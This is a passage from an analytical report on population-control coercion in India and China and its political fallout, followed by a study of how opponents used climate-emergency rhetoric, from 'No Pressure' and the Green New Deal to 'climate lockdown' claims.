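The damage to public health may have been greater. Pelras and Renk used a 1982 survey of rural households to study this. They scored each state's coercion as the number of sterilisations above its target, divided by the target, so a state that aimed for 100,000 and carried out 200,000 scores 1. They compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same village.

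A one-point rise in the score was associated with a fall of about 14 percentage points in the chance that a younger child had received any vaccine, from an average of 75 per cent. For the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, which only about a fifth of the children had received, the fall was about 7 points, or roughly a third of the average rate. Pelras and Renk estimate that six million fewer children were vaccinated nationwide.

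The result for any vaccine is fairly solid, since it holds in both comparisons after a correction for the small number of states. The triple-vaccine result is less certain, because in the comparison between siblings it could easily be chance. Pelras and Renk could not measure trust directly, so they inferred it by ruling out other explanations. Health facilities and staff had not declined more in coercive states, and mothers there breastfed for just as long, so they had not stopped looking after their children's health. Educated parents reacted more strongly than uneducated ones, perhaps because they followed the news.

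Evidence that the distrust lasted for decades is weaker. In *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, Sur (2021) traces partly to the sterilisation campaign the habit, common among Indian households, of paying unqualified private practitioners when qualified public doctors are free. Sur's election paper also reports lower confidence in politicians in 2011–12 in the states that had sterilised more aggressively, but the difference is tiny, about 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 3 for a state with the average increase in sterilisations.

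Voluntary family planning suffered at once. Sterilisations fell below a million in the year after the election, and the new government dropped "family planning" from the health ministry's name. In *India's Population Policy*, written soon afterwards, World Bank staff member Gulhati called the Emergency a major setback and expected that new initiatives would have to wait. Officials stopped pushing vasectomies and turned to sterilising women, for whom the operation is riskier. In the 2015–16 national family health survey, female sterilisation accounted for 36 per cent and male sterilisation for 0.3 per cent, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*.

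### Did Western advocates cause these programmes?

American advocates influenced India's general population policy much more clearly than they influenced the Emergency. In the 1950s the World Bank commissioned two American economists, Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover, to model how population growth affected the Indian economy. Their conclusion that high fertility held back development persuaded many Indian policy makers. During the Emergency, direct foreign assistance paid for about a tenth of the family-planning budget. Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, visited India in November 1976 and praised the government's political will. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister who ran China's programme.

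None of that explains why the coercion came during the Emergency. India had begun a national family planning programme in 1951, sterilisations in 1956 and mass sterilisation camps in 1971, and foreigners had been urging it to go faster for a decade before the Emergency. In 1975 Indira Gandhi jailed the politicians and silenced the newspapers that would have objected to force. Aiyar (2025) argues in the Hindustan Times that Sanjay Gandhi used family planning to strengthen his hold on the Congress party. A historian whose work appears on Indian History Collective sees the Emergency as a turning point in the history of the Indian state.

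There is very little evidence that Ehrlich influenced the campaign. Maharashtra's limit of three children matches his recommendation, but he had taken the idea from Indian officials. Demsas is right that the government adopted a policy Ehrlich had advocated, but this does not show that it acted because of him, and nobody has identified an Indian official who said it did.

China's case is similar. The government had already brought fertility down from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, with a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. It then added the one-child limit. In 1983, officials carried out about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces part of the scientific case for the limit to Song Jian, a missile engineer who met European population modelling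 at a conference in Helsinki in 1978 and adapted it to China. Other scholars think she overstates his role, and that Deng Xiaoping's circle wanted strict limits anyway to raise income per head.

*The Cruelty Is the Point*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank that favours technological solutions, states that Ehrlich inspired the one-child policy and puts the number of "missing girls" at 20 million. It offers no evidence that Ehrlich inspired the policy. If Greenhalgh is right, the Western influence came from computer models of limits to growth, and Ehrlich's role was at most indirect, as one of many people who had made such models seem urgent.

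### Coercion in American law

At the United Nations' next population conference, in Mexico City in August 1984, the Reagan administration's delegates declared that population growth was in itself neutral and that free markets would solve most of the problems people blamed on it. Ten years earlier, the Americans had pressed other countries to set targets. The delegates also announced what became known as the Mexico City policy, which allowed foreign organisations to receive American family-planning money only if they agreed not to perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from other donors.

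This policy concerned only abortion, which is a separate issue from coercion. A clinic could lose its funding for referring a woman for an abortion she freely wanted. Opponents could combine the two issues more easily because officials in China were forcing women to have abortions. Steven Mosher, an American who had done research in a Guangdong village, described forced abortions late in pregnancy, and the Washington Post ran a series on China's programme in January 1985. According to The Conversation, conservatives ignored China's later reforms of its programme.

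That summer Congress passed the Kemp–Kasten amendment, sponsored by two Republicans, Jack Kemp and Robert Kasten. It bars American money for any organisation that the president finds "supports or participates in the management of" a programme of coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation. The target was the UN Population Fund, which had a programme in China. The administration withheld $10 million of the American contribution to the fund in 1985 and all of it from 1986. Since then Democratic presidents have generally restored the money and Republican presidents have withdrawn it, most recently in 2025. The Mexico City policy has also changed with the party in the White House.

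In May 2002 a State Department team went to China, found no evidence that the UN Population Fund had knowingly supported coercion, and recommended releasing $34 million to it. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, withheld the money anyway. He counted the fund's help as support for coercion because he judged that it made the Chinese programme more effective. His reading had some basis, since couples in the counties where the fund worked still faced heavy fines for extra children. But the fund had chosen those counties to show that family planning could work without birth quotas, so withdrawing from them might not have reduced coercion.

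The best evidence on the effects of cuts concerns the Mexico City policy. Nina Brooks, Eran Bendavid and Grant Miller studied about 740,000 women in 26 African countries between 1995 and 2014. In a 2019 paper, they compared countries that depended heavily on American family-planning aid with those that depended on it less, before, during and after the policy. While it was in force, from 2001 to 2008, abortions in the heavily dependent countries rose by about 40 per cent relative to the others, and use of modern contraception fell by about 14 per cent. Both changes largely reversed after President Obama lifted the policy.

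Organisations that refused the condition had also been supplying contraceptives, which would explain the pattern. Women often hide abortions from interviewers, so the absolute numbers are probably too low, but it is hard to think of a reporting error that would appear in 2001 and disappear in 2009. The policy seems to have increased abortions, which it was meant to discourage. The evidence for the UN Population Fund is weaker, because it is the fund's own projection that the $34 million it lost in 2002 would have prevented 800,000 abortions.

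### Cairo

Feminists who supported contraception had also been attacking sterilisation quotas, and they had more influence on the movement than its conservative enemies did. At the 1994 conference in Cairo, 179 governments adopted a programme based on women's health, education and right to choose. They rejected coercion and agreed that governments should not impose targets or quotas on family-planning workers. India ended its system of contraceptive targets in 1996.

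Some demographers thought the movement had given up too much. They argued that donors lost interest in family planning once it became one of many health services, although AIDS programmes were also competing for the same money. Not every clinic reformed under the new principles. Outlook India reports about four million sterilisations in India in 2013–14, and more than 700 related deaths between 2009 and 2012.

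### The Holdren affair

By 2009 the main campaigning groups had officially given up coercion, but their opponents could still quote the old books. That February, at the Senate hearing on Holdren's appointment as President Obama's science adviser, Republican senator David Vitter asked him whether he thought setting an optimal population was a proper role of government. Holdren said no. The Senate confirmed him in March without a recorded dissent.

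The passages from *Ecoscience* reached a wide audience only in July, when a blogger posted scans of the pages and broadcasters, including Beck, covered them. Holdren's office replied that the material came from a three-decade-old textbook with three authors, that he had addressed the question at his hearing, and that he had never advocated forced sterilisation. Paul and Anne Ehrlich also said in a statement that the book had described such measures without recommending them. Neither reply addressed the sentence about countries that might have to resort to coercion.

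The affair did Holdren very little harm. He stayed in the post until January 2017, longer than any science adviser before him. It helped that the scandal came after the only vote on him, and that he could point to the answer he had given Vitter under questioning five months before it.

### Ehrlich's death and the PNAS tribute

After Ehrlich's death in March 2026, hostile obituaries again combined his failed forecast with his support for coercion. Wein's *The bomb that fizzled* (2026), in a medical humanities journal, called the death a reminder of the dangers of hubris in forecasting, neglect of human inventiveness and "authoritarian control of society". The Breakthrough Institute essay reported hundreds of attacks on social media that week and announced, "I come not to add nuance, but to pile on." The Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* (2026) called him an apostle of population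 control and linked him to a "postwar moral panic".

Ehrlich's later remarks made him hard to excuse. "My language would be even more apocalyptic today," he said in 2015, in a remark reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. The regrets he expressed were about emphasis. According to The Conversation, he wished he had written more about overconsumption and equity. He also said in the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* that no scientist in a lively field still believes exactly what they said 50 years earlier.

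Paul Ehrlich's defenders mostly wrote about subjects other than coercion. This Is My Earth's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich and His Ecological Legacy*, by a friend of fifteen years, praised a brilliant scientist who would not stay silent about injustice or environmental destruction. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, stressed Ehrlich's belief that scientists have a duty to speak out. Population Connection (2026) put him on the cover of its June magazine and mentioned both his fame and his notoriety.

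A more direct defence of Ehrlich is that he identified a real problem but got the date wrong. Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat did much to prevent the predicted famines, said in 1970 that his work had only delayed the problem. A historian writing in The Conversation before Ehrlich's death asked for a "less hysterical hearing" on similar grounds, because population growth makes climate change worse and some 8,500 young children were dying of malnutrition every day. These arguments support Ehrlich's concern about population, but they do not justify the coercion.

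The argument resumed when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), a leading American journal, published a tribute to Ehrlich on 18 November. By Demsas's account, it called him a visionary, discussed his butterfly research at length and gave one paragraph to *The Population Bomb*. That paragraph said critics had objected to the book's tone and its "failed predictions" (quotation marks in the original). On 1 December, *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (Bolt, 2026) attacked the tribute on the conservative site Townhall.

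Demsas followed two days later in The Argument, an American magazine. She accepted that a eulogy can leave out a man's bad driving, but thought a journal praising someone's vision should say what it was, including the forced sterilisation. She also compared the tribute with the journal's retrospectives on scientists such as Stephen Hawking, whose prediction about merging black holes was confirmed in 2025.

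Demsas has the stronger argument. Readers can admire Ehrlich's work on butterflies without admiring his politics, but most of them had heard of him because of his politics. Leaving out the coercion also gave his critics, eight months after his death, a new story about scientists who would not mention it.

### Which losses came from what?

The population movement won money and laws even while its drastic proposals were new. American aid for population programmes grew from about $35 million in 1968 to more than $120 million in 1972, while Ehrlich was a regular guest on The Tonight Show. In 1970 President Nixon signed a law that funded family planning in the United States. The drastic proposals may have helped the moderates by making free contraceptives seem a modest request, though many officials were already worried about population before *The Population Bomb* appeared.

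The largest losses followed policies that governments carried out. Sterilisation camps and quotas caused the collapse of India's programme after 1977 and the fall in vaccination, and both would have happened even if no American had written about compulsion. Congress passed the Kemp–Kasten amendment in response to China's population programme, and worded it to cover what programmes did, not what anyone had proposed.

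The Mexico City policy arose from opposition to abortion rather than to coercion. The International Planned Parenthood Federation ran voluntary clinics, but it lost its American funding in the 1980s because it would not accept the policy's conditions on abortion. Its case is the closest one here to a comparison group, and it suggests that a better record on coercion would not have protected other organisations from the policy. The anti-abortion movement would very probably have sought such a rule even if population programmes had never used coercion.

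Failed forecasts hurt the movement in a different way, by making population growth seem less urgent. When harvests grew faster than population and birth rates fell, voters and officials had less reason to hurry, and economists who thought population growth was harmless could get the Reagan administration to listen. Much of this would have happened even if Ehrlich had predicted nothing. But he had named a decade for his predictions, so his opponents could show he was wrong without arguing about economics.

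Some of the later silence about population was unrelated to coercion or failed forecasts. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, explains in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* that for years she left the subject out of her climate talks because fossil fuels were the main cause of warming. The Sierra Club, which had co-published Ehrlich's book, gave a similar reason in 2022, writing that family planning was not a climate measure. It has since closed its population programme.

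The proposals did most of their damage to the reputations of the people who made them and of groups associated with them. Because Ehrlich had urged the sterilisation of Indian fathers in print, opponents could present the Emergency as his movement's programme, and groups that had always opposed compulsion had to explain how they differed. No one can measure how many donors or legislators this put off. It probably did the movement real harm, but the harm would have been much smaller if India and China had never used coercion.

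## What did climate emergency campaigners demand, and how did opponents respond?

Most people who called climate change an emergency wanted governments to pass ordinary laws faster. A few argued for suspending democracy or sabotaging pipelines. Opponents used those proposals less than they used a comedy film, a congresswoman's fact sheet, an economist's warning and a teenager's post on Twitter, none of which called for either measure. All four embarrassed campaigners, but party loyalty, energy bills and industry lobbying probably did much more to turn people against climate policy.

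### What a declaration commits a council to

Darebin, a council in suburban Melbourne, declared a climate emergency in December 2016, and more than 2,000 councils and parliaments have since done the same. A British council that declares one typically promises to cut its own net emissions to zero by about 2030, write an action plan, report on progress and ask central government for money. The declaration gives the council no new legal powers. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but the climate emergency motion that Parliament passed in May 2019 did not invoke that law.

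The following month ministers changed the national target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero. Their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, had recommended this the day after the motion passed, but had been working on the advice for about six months, so the motion cannot have prompted the recommendation. The protests may have helped ministers accept it quickly. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day Justin Trudeau's government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline to the Pacific coast.

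The word "emergency" is much stronger than the commitment a council makes by declaring one, so campaigners face two contradictory complaints. People who take the word literally may fear for their liberties, while people who look at what the council did may conclude that nobody meant it. Opponents on the right have made both complaints. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who accepts climate science, expressed a version of that fear about liberties in 2019, when he argued that emergency politics puts a single deadline above every other public aim.

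### Deadlines, authoritarian power and sabotage

Extinction Rebellion's deadline for net-zero emissions was 2025. The Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, judged 2050 the earliest credible date for the whole country. About 23 million British homes had gas boilers in 2019, so meeting the 2025 deadline would have meant replacing more than 9,000 a day or offsetting their emissions. No government could have done that by persuasion. The group left the method to a citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot to reflect the population, so critics could fill in the missing measures themselves.

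Extinction Rebellion wanted the government to be "led by" the decisions of a citizens' assembly, which would have put the assembly above elected MPs. In 2020, six parliamentary committees convened an advisory assembly and asked its 108 members how Britain should reach net zero by 2050. Their recommendations were fairly moderate. They supported higher taxes on frequent flyers, an end to sales of new petrol cars by 2035 at the latest, and a voluntary cut of 20 to 40 per cent in meat and dairy consumption.

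Policy Exchange, a conservative think tank, called Extinction Rebellion extremist in July 2019 and urged ministers to tighten the law on protest. Parliament did so in 2022 and 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said the think tank had helped the government draft the legislation. The new laws hurt the movement, but the offences they created cover acts such as blocking roads and locking oneself to objects, so Parliament was responding to the group's tactics rather than its demands.

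Lovelock's remark about putting democracy on hold was too vague to be a plan, because he did not say who should govern, for how long, or what they would do that an elected government could not. He was 90 and led no campaign. Two years later he told an American news site that his books had been alarmist, and sceptics quoted that as eagerly as they had quoted his remark about democracy.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga made a much more careful argument in the American Political Science Review in December 2021. He divided a government's legitimacy into two parts. Foundational legitimacy depends on keeping people safe, and contingent legitimacy depends on how the government rules, such as whether it holds elections and respects rights. The two are usually compatible. Mittiga argued that safety comes first when they conflict, and that this is why many people accepted severe limits on movement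 during the Covid pandemic. He considered climate change a graver threat, so authoritarian measures might become legitimate if nothing else would work. One of his examples was barring people with close ties to fossil-fuel companies from public office. He presented the conclusion as unsettling, and as a reason to act early so that nobody would face the choice.

The weak point in Mittiga's argument is its assumption that authoritarian power would work. The sociologist Nico Stehr had already argued in Nature in 2015 that scientists who found democracy inconvenient were overrating what autocrats can do. China's record supports either side, since it installs more than half of the world's new solar panels and burns more than half of the world's coal. The comparison with the pandemic is also misleading, because lockdowns ended within months or a couple of years, while warming will last for generations.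 A ruler who no longer had to face elections could drop the climate policy and keep the power. Mittiga's reasoning may hold in the abstract, but it gives very little support to any actual government that wants to suspend elections.

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, addressed activists instead of governments. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), he argued that the climate movement had learned its strict non-violence from a selective history, which left out the suffragettes who smashed windows and burned empty buildings and the armed wing of the campaign against apartheid. Malm wanted activists to damage fossil-fuel equipment and luxuries such as large cars, without hurting anyone, until investors found new projects too risky. One of his examples shows how hard this would be. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya burned machinery and pierced sections of the Dakota Access oil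 pipeline in 2016 and 2017. It still opened in June 2017, and a judge later sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison.

### "No Pressure" (2010)

The 10:10 campaign asked people and organisations to cut their carbon emissions by 10 per cent in a year. About 91,000 people and 3,500 businesses in Britain had signed up by October 2010, according to Marketing Week's *10:10 video removed after sparking controversy*, and the new coalition government had promised to cut its own emissions by the same amount.

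On 1 October the campaign released a four-minute film by Richard Curtis, the screenwriter of *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. A friendly teacher asks her class to help. When two children don't want to, she tells them there is "no pressure", then presses a red button and blows them up. Milmo (2010), in *Climate change film blows up in Richard Curtis's face*, describes their classmates as "blood-smeared". Adults, including the footballer David Ginola, die the same way in later scenes.

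Franny Armstrong, the film-maker who founded 10:10, had told the Guardian beforehand that the explosions were "just a joke for the mini-movie". Opponents treated the joke as evidence of what campaigners really wanted. James Delingpole, a Daily Telegraph blogger, called it eco-fascism. The American Spectator's *Positively Giddy Franny* reprinted Armstrong's excited posts from the days before the release, such as "Ever wondered what the inside of David Ginola looks like?" Armstrong obviously did not want to kill anyone, but the film is only funny to viewers who already think that people who refuse to cut their emissions deserve what happens to them, so those people understandably did not find it funny.

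10:10 withdrew the film within hours and apologised twice. In a statement quoted by Hexus, Sony, one of the campaign's backers, still called the film "ill-conceived and tasteless" and said it was "disassociating itself from 10:10 at this time". Bill McKibben, whose group 350.org was organising a day of action with 10:10 that month, also condemned the film.

Sony gave the film as its reason, so this loss is as well established as any in the history of climate campaigning, but it was small. The government went on to cut emissions from its own offices by almost 14 per cent in the year, more than it had promised, and 10:10 still exists under the name Possible.

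### The Green New Deal and the cows (2019)

On 7 February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced a resolution for a Green New Deal, a ten-year programme of public investment to bring American net emissions to zero. It also promised jobs, housing and health care. The plan would have been extremely expensive, but nothing in it was drastic.

Ocasio-Cortez's staff sent reporters a list of questions and answers, the *Green New Deal FAQ*, and put a version on her website. They explained that they had chosen net-zero emissions rather than zero because they weren't sure they could "fully get rid of farting cows and airplanes that fast". Elsewhere they proposed building high-speed rail until air travel "stops becoming necessary", and promised economic security to people "unable or unwilling to work". In the line about cows, the staff were conceding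 that cows and aeroplanes would still be around in ten years, but "that fast" suggested they would have liked to get rid of them eventually.

The office soon deleted the web page, but the mockery continued. Two days after the launch, President Trump tweeted that the plan would "permanently eliminate all Planes, Cars, Cows, Oil, Gas & the Military", as PolitiFact records. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming said goodbye to dairy, beef and family ranches, according to The Counter's *Sorry, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but “farting cows” aren’t the problem*. When Senator Rick Scott of Florida also brought up air travel, PolitiFact checked the resolution and found no mention of aeroplanes.

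Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, then arranged a vote on the resolution. Inside Climate News' *Senate’s Green New Deal Vote* explains that he wrote a binding version, which allowed him to skip the committee hearings where experts would have testified. The motion to take it up needed 60 votes and got none on 26 March. Fifty-seven senators voted against it, including three Democrats and an independent who usually sided with them, and 43 Democrats and allies voted "present" in protest. AP (2019) reported that Republicans wanted a wedge issue for the 2020 elections.

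McConnell (2019), in *‘Green New Deal’ Fails in Senate*, told the chamber the next day that Democrats could not bring themselves to reject an end to American oil, coal, gas and nuclear power within a decade. The nuclear claim came from the FAQ, whose drafters wanted no new plants and hoped to close the old ones as soon as possible. The resolution allowed any zero-emission source. McConnell also said the plan could cost more than the world's entire output in 2017. He was probably relying on an estimate of up to $93 trillion by the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, most of which was for health care and guaranteed jobs. The sponsors had made their climate plan easy to attack on cost by including those promises.

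The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, chose to attack the Democrats for timidity. Its *Profiles in Courage* (2019) asked why senators who spoke of an "existential threat" had refused to vote for their own remedy. The question was unfair because the vote was designed to embarrass them, but it is a natural one to ask of anyone who uses such language.

Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, surveyed about 1,000 registered voters in December 2018 and about 1,100 in April 2019. In December hardly any had heard of the Green New Deal, but after reading a short description 81 per cent supported it, including 64 per cent of Republicans. By April support among conservative Republicans had dropped by about 25 points to 32 per cent. Support among moderate Republicans fell less, to 64 per cent, and support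 among Democrats barely changed. Gizmodo's *Thanks to Fox News, Republicans Now Hate the Green New Deal* reports that 85 per cent of Republicans who had heard nothing about the plan supported it, compared with 4 per cent of those who had heard a lot.

That 81-point gap overstates the effect of news coverage, because Republicans who follow politics closely are already more partisan. The December figures also made the plan look more popular because the description did not mention that Democrats had proposed it. The pollsters expected Republican support to fall once people knew, according to DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019). Republicans who often watched Fox News were more hostile to the plan even after Gustafson and colleagues adjusted for other differences, and Fox covered it more than CNN and MSNBC combined. But the researchers warned that Fox viewing might reflect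 other influences, such as a dislike of socialism, as Courthouse News reports.

Nobody asked voters about the FAQ, so its share of the damage is unknown. It was probably small, because even without the line about cows, Republicans could still have attacked the cost, the guaranteed jobs and Ocasio-Cortez herself, whom Fox was already covering heavily.

The name "Green New Deal" did more lasting harm. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order with a section headed "Terminating the Green New Deal". Following instructions from Vaeth and Hassett (2025) in *Guidance Regarding Section 7 of the Executive Order Unleashing American Energy*, officials used that section to freeze money from two laws that Joe Biden had signed. One of those laws was mainly about roads, bridges and other infrastructure, and 19 Republican senators had voted for it. St. John, in *Trump freezes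 funding under Inflation Reduction Act and infrastructure law*, points out that Trump applies the label to a range of energy policies he dislikes. However, Biden's campaign called the Green New Deal a crucial framework in 2020, and two years later he signed the largest climate spending law in American history. The campaigners who made the plan famous can claim some credit for that law.

### "Climate lockdown" (2020)

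In September 2020, Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, wrote in *Avoiding a climate lockdown* (Mazzucato, 2020) that "the world may need to resort to lockdowns again", this time because of the climate. Under such a lockdown, governments might limit private cars, ban red meat and make fossil-fuel companies stop drilling. Her next sentence began "To avoid such a scenario", and the rest of the article argues for alternatives involving company law, green investment and conditions on bailouts. But she did write that a lockdown might become necessary, so critics had some basis for saying that she could imagine supporting one.

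Three days later NewsBusters, an American site that looks for liberal bias in the media, said in a headline that an organisation funded by George Soros and Bill Gates thought the world might need a climate lockdown. The Washington Times printed her sentence about avoiding one but called the article a "trial balloon", so readers could take the disclaimer as cover for the real plan.

Maharasingam-Shah and Vaux (2021), in *‘Climate Lockdown’ and the Culture Wars*, traced the phrase "climate lockdown" across social media for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism. Steve Milloy of the Heartland Institute, which campaigns against climate policy, had used it as an accusation in April 2020, five months before Mazzucato's article, but few people noticed. The number of tweets about climate lockdowns rose from 26 in the two weeks before her article to 2,777 in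 the week after it.

The next surge came in March 2021, when the Guardian ran a headline implying that the world would need a lockdown every two years to meet its climate goals. The study it reported on was about emissions cuts as large as those during the pandemic, and the newspaper corrected the headline within hours. People who already believed in the plot took the correction as proof of a cover-up.

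Maharasingam-Shah and Vaux conclude that careless headlines in respectable outlets spread the idea more than dedicated deniers did, and they advise campaigners to avoid ominous language. Their data on timing support the first point, but the advice is less convincing. They counted mentions, which do not show how many people believed the claim, and their total of about 29,000 tweets over sixteen months is small for Twitter. Campaigners also could not have prevented the busiest week by choosing different words. It came in August 2021, when Canadian journalists asked the Conservative leader about a candidate's leaflet warning of "rolling lockdowns".

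In November 2022 Oxfordshire County Council approved a trial of six "traffic filters" in Oxford, cameras that would be used to fine drivers for using certain roads at certain hours. Residents could get permits to drive through the filters on 100 days a year, and could drive anywhere in the city at any time by taking another route. The city council had separately proposed "15-minute neighbourhoods", with shops and clinics within a short walk of every home. People online conflated the two schemes and claimed they were a plan to confine residents to their districts. Oxfordshire County Council (2022) reported that staff and councillors received so much abuse that the councils went to the police.

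About 2,000 people marched in Oxford on 18 February 2023. Very few of them lived there, according to *15 minute neighbourhoods and the rise of climate denialism* (2023), an LSE blog post by a local resident who sympathised with the council. The resident reports that polls in the city favoured the traffic schemes by about two to one. Local opponents mostly had ordinary complaints, such as lost trade and worse traffic on the main roads. They took about a fifth of the vote in parts of east Oxford in 2022, and in March 2023 came within five points of Labour on two outlying estates. Some opposition to the schemes would therefore have existed without any talk of a climate lockdown.

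That October the transport secretary, Mark Harper, told the Conservative Party conference that the idea of councils deciding "how often you go to the shops" was sinister, implying that some councils planned to do so. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is the 15-minute cities conspiracy theory?* (2023) quotes the speech. Full Fact reported in *No evidence councils are planning to restrict when residents can go* that it had found no council with such a plan. It asked Harper for a correction, but he did not reply.

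The filters went live late, on 28 September 2026. The council blames a long road closure, and there is no evidence that the protests caused the delay. In the first month, buses on one main route ran 35 per cent faster than in the winter of 2022–23, and every park-and-ride site had more users, according to Oxfordshire County Council's *Park and ride use and city centre footfall rise in first month*. The council has not yet published car journey times, and admits there have been complaints about congestion on another road.

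### Greta Thunberg's five years

On 21 June 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swedish schoolgirl, tweeted that "a top climate scientist" had warned that climate change would "wipe out humanity" unless people stopped using fossil fuels "over the next five years". Two months later she began the school strike that made her famous.

Thunberg was quoting an article on Grit Post, a small liberal news site that has since closed. Its headline attributed the warning to James Anderson, a Harvard chemist who had given a talk about melting Arctic ice. Anderson told FactCheck.org that the line was a "complete fabrication" (*Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change*, 2023). Thunberg had deleted the post by March 2023, and Young presented it as a failed prophecy in *Greta Thunberg deletes 2018 tweet saying world will end in 2023*. That June, on the post's fifth anniversary,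 Donald Trump Jr. told his followers that she had predicted "the beginning of the end of the world" for that day.

FactCheck.org is right that the five years in Thunberg's post were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not a date for extinction. But read literally, the post still means that humanity is now doomed, because nobody met the deadline. No serious body of evidence supported that in 2018 or supports it today. Thunberg, who was 15, had repeated a false claim from a poor source.

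Critics could have made a better case against Anderson himself. He had said that at the current rate of loss the Arctic would have no floating ice within five years, but it still has a good deal of ice. He now attributes the remaining ice to protection from Greenland. His forecast never became notorious, presumably because few people have heard of him.

Some conservative writers were careful with the facts. The Washington Free Beacon (2023), for example, mocked the post but told readers that Anderson had disowned the quotation. The story still went viral again in March 2024, Snopes found. In September 2026, an Issues & Insights editorial printed Thunberg's line alongside Ehrlich's famine forecast and Jacob Coxon's warning about AI. It attributed the line to Thunberg and did not mention a scientist.

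### Who declared an emergency?

In December 2020 Milloy and a fellow campaigner, Marc Morano, claimed on Fox News that Biden was under pressure to declare a climate crisis and use emergency powers to impose lockdowns. Environmental groups did press him to declare an emergency, mainly so he could stop oil exports and offshore drilling. He never declared one, although he told an interviewer in 2023 that "practically speaking" he had.

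Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, under the same 1976 law that the environmental groups had wanted Biden to use. American oil production was at a record high at the time. He ordered agencies to speed up permits for energy projects, and defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower but not wind or solar. The Interior Department then shortened some environmental reviews, which could take a year or more, to 14 or 28 days. Democrats in the Senate tried to end the emergency that February and lost by 52 votes to 47.

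Campaigners' language probably did not cause any of this. Trump had already used the law in 2019 to pay for a border wall, despite objections from Republicans such as Marco Rubio, who feared that a Democratic president would one day do the same for climate change. But people who argue for emergency powers can expect opponents to hold them eventually, and because environmental groups had asked one president to go around Congress on energy, it was harder for them to object on principle when another did so.

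### Bill Gates changes his tone

Bill Gates, who has put billions of dollars into clean energy, published a memo on 28 October 2025, shortly before that year's UN climate conference. He wrote that climate change was serious, especially for poor people, but would not end civilisation. He thought a "doomsday outlook" had led campaigners to focus too much on near-term emissions targets and too little on health and farming in poor countries.

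Trump announced that he had won the war on the "Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong. Gates's memo contained no such admission, and he called Trump's claim a gigantic misreading of it. Some climate scientists were annoyed by the memo itself. Michael Mann, of the University of Pennsylvania, thought Gates had it backwards, because climate change is one of the main threats to poor countries.

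Gates's point about tone may still be right, since he was writing for governments and donors as well as for Trump's supporters. But careful language evidently gives little protection from an opponent who disregards its meaning. Gates used moderate words, called for more innovation and said plainly that climate change was a real problem, yet within a day Trump was citing him as support for the claim that it was not.

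### Why else did people turn against climate policy?

Campaigners answer that opponents attacked moderate proposals just as hard, and the record largely supports them. In 1997, long before anyone declared a climate emergency, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries from emissions limits or seriously harm the American economy. Oil, coal and car companies had lobbied against such limits since 1989 through the Global Climate Coalition. In 2009 Democrats proposed tradable emission permits, a method that a Republican president had used against acid rain. Opponents called it "cap and tax", and the proposal never passed the Senate. Voters in Washington State rejected a modest carbon fee in 2018 after opponents spent a record $31 million, most of it from the oil industry, campaigning against it.

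The frankest account of opponents' tactics comes from Australia, where the Labor government put a price on carbon in 2012 and Tony Abbott won the next election on a promise to "axe the tax". Peta Credlin, his chief of staff, later said that it had not really been a carbon tax and that Abbott's team had presented it as one to have a fight about household bills. This attack, which she called "brutal retail politics", did not depend on anything alarming that a campaigner had said.

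Party loyalty matters most in the United States. Egan and Mullin, in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, describe how Republicans and Democrats showed similar concern about the climate thirty years ago, then moved apart as American politics in general polarised. That process was well under way before Thunberg was born. In March 2025 Gallup found that 48 per cent of Americans expected global warming to threaten them seriously in their lifetimes, the highest share it had recorded. Four months later Congress cut short most of the tax credits for wind and solar power, with only Republican votes. The change in policy followed a change in who held power, not a collapse in public concern.

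In 2021, 54 per cent of people in Britain told Ipsos and King's College London that the country should reach net zero before 2050. By 2025 only 29 per cent did. YouGov recorded record concern about the environment in June 2019, around the time Extinction Rebellion was blocking bridges, whereas support should have started falling then if emergency rhetoric had put people off. It fell during the years when gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and a typical household's annual energy bill roughly doubled to £2,500 even with government help. The timing only suggests that energy bills were the cause, because the same years also saw the end of the pandemic and the rise of Reform UK, a right-wing party that opposes net zero.

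The politicians who have abandoned the target also talk mainly about money. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said in March 2025 that Britain could not reach net zero by 2050 without lowering living standards or going bankrupt. In October 2025 her party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. In June 2026 a Reform-led council said it would save over £2 million by dropping its net zero programme (Lepone, 2026, *Council to axe net zero agenda in bid to save £2m*).

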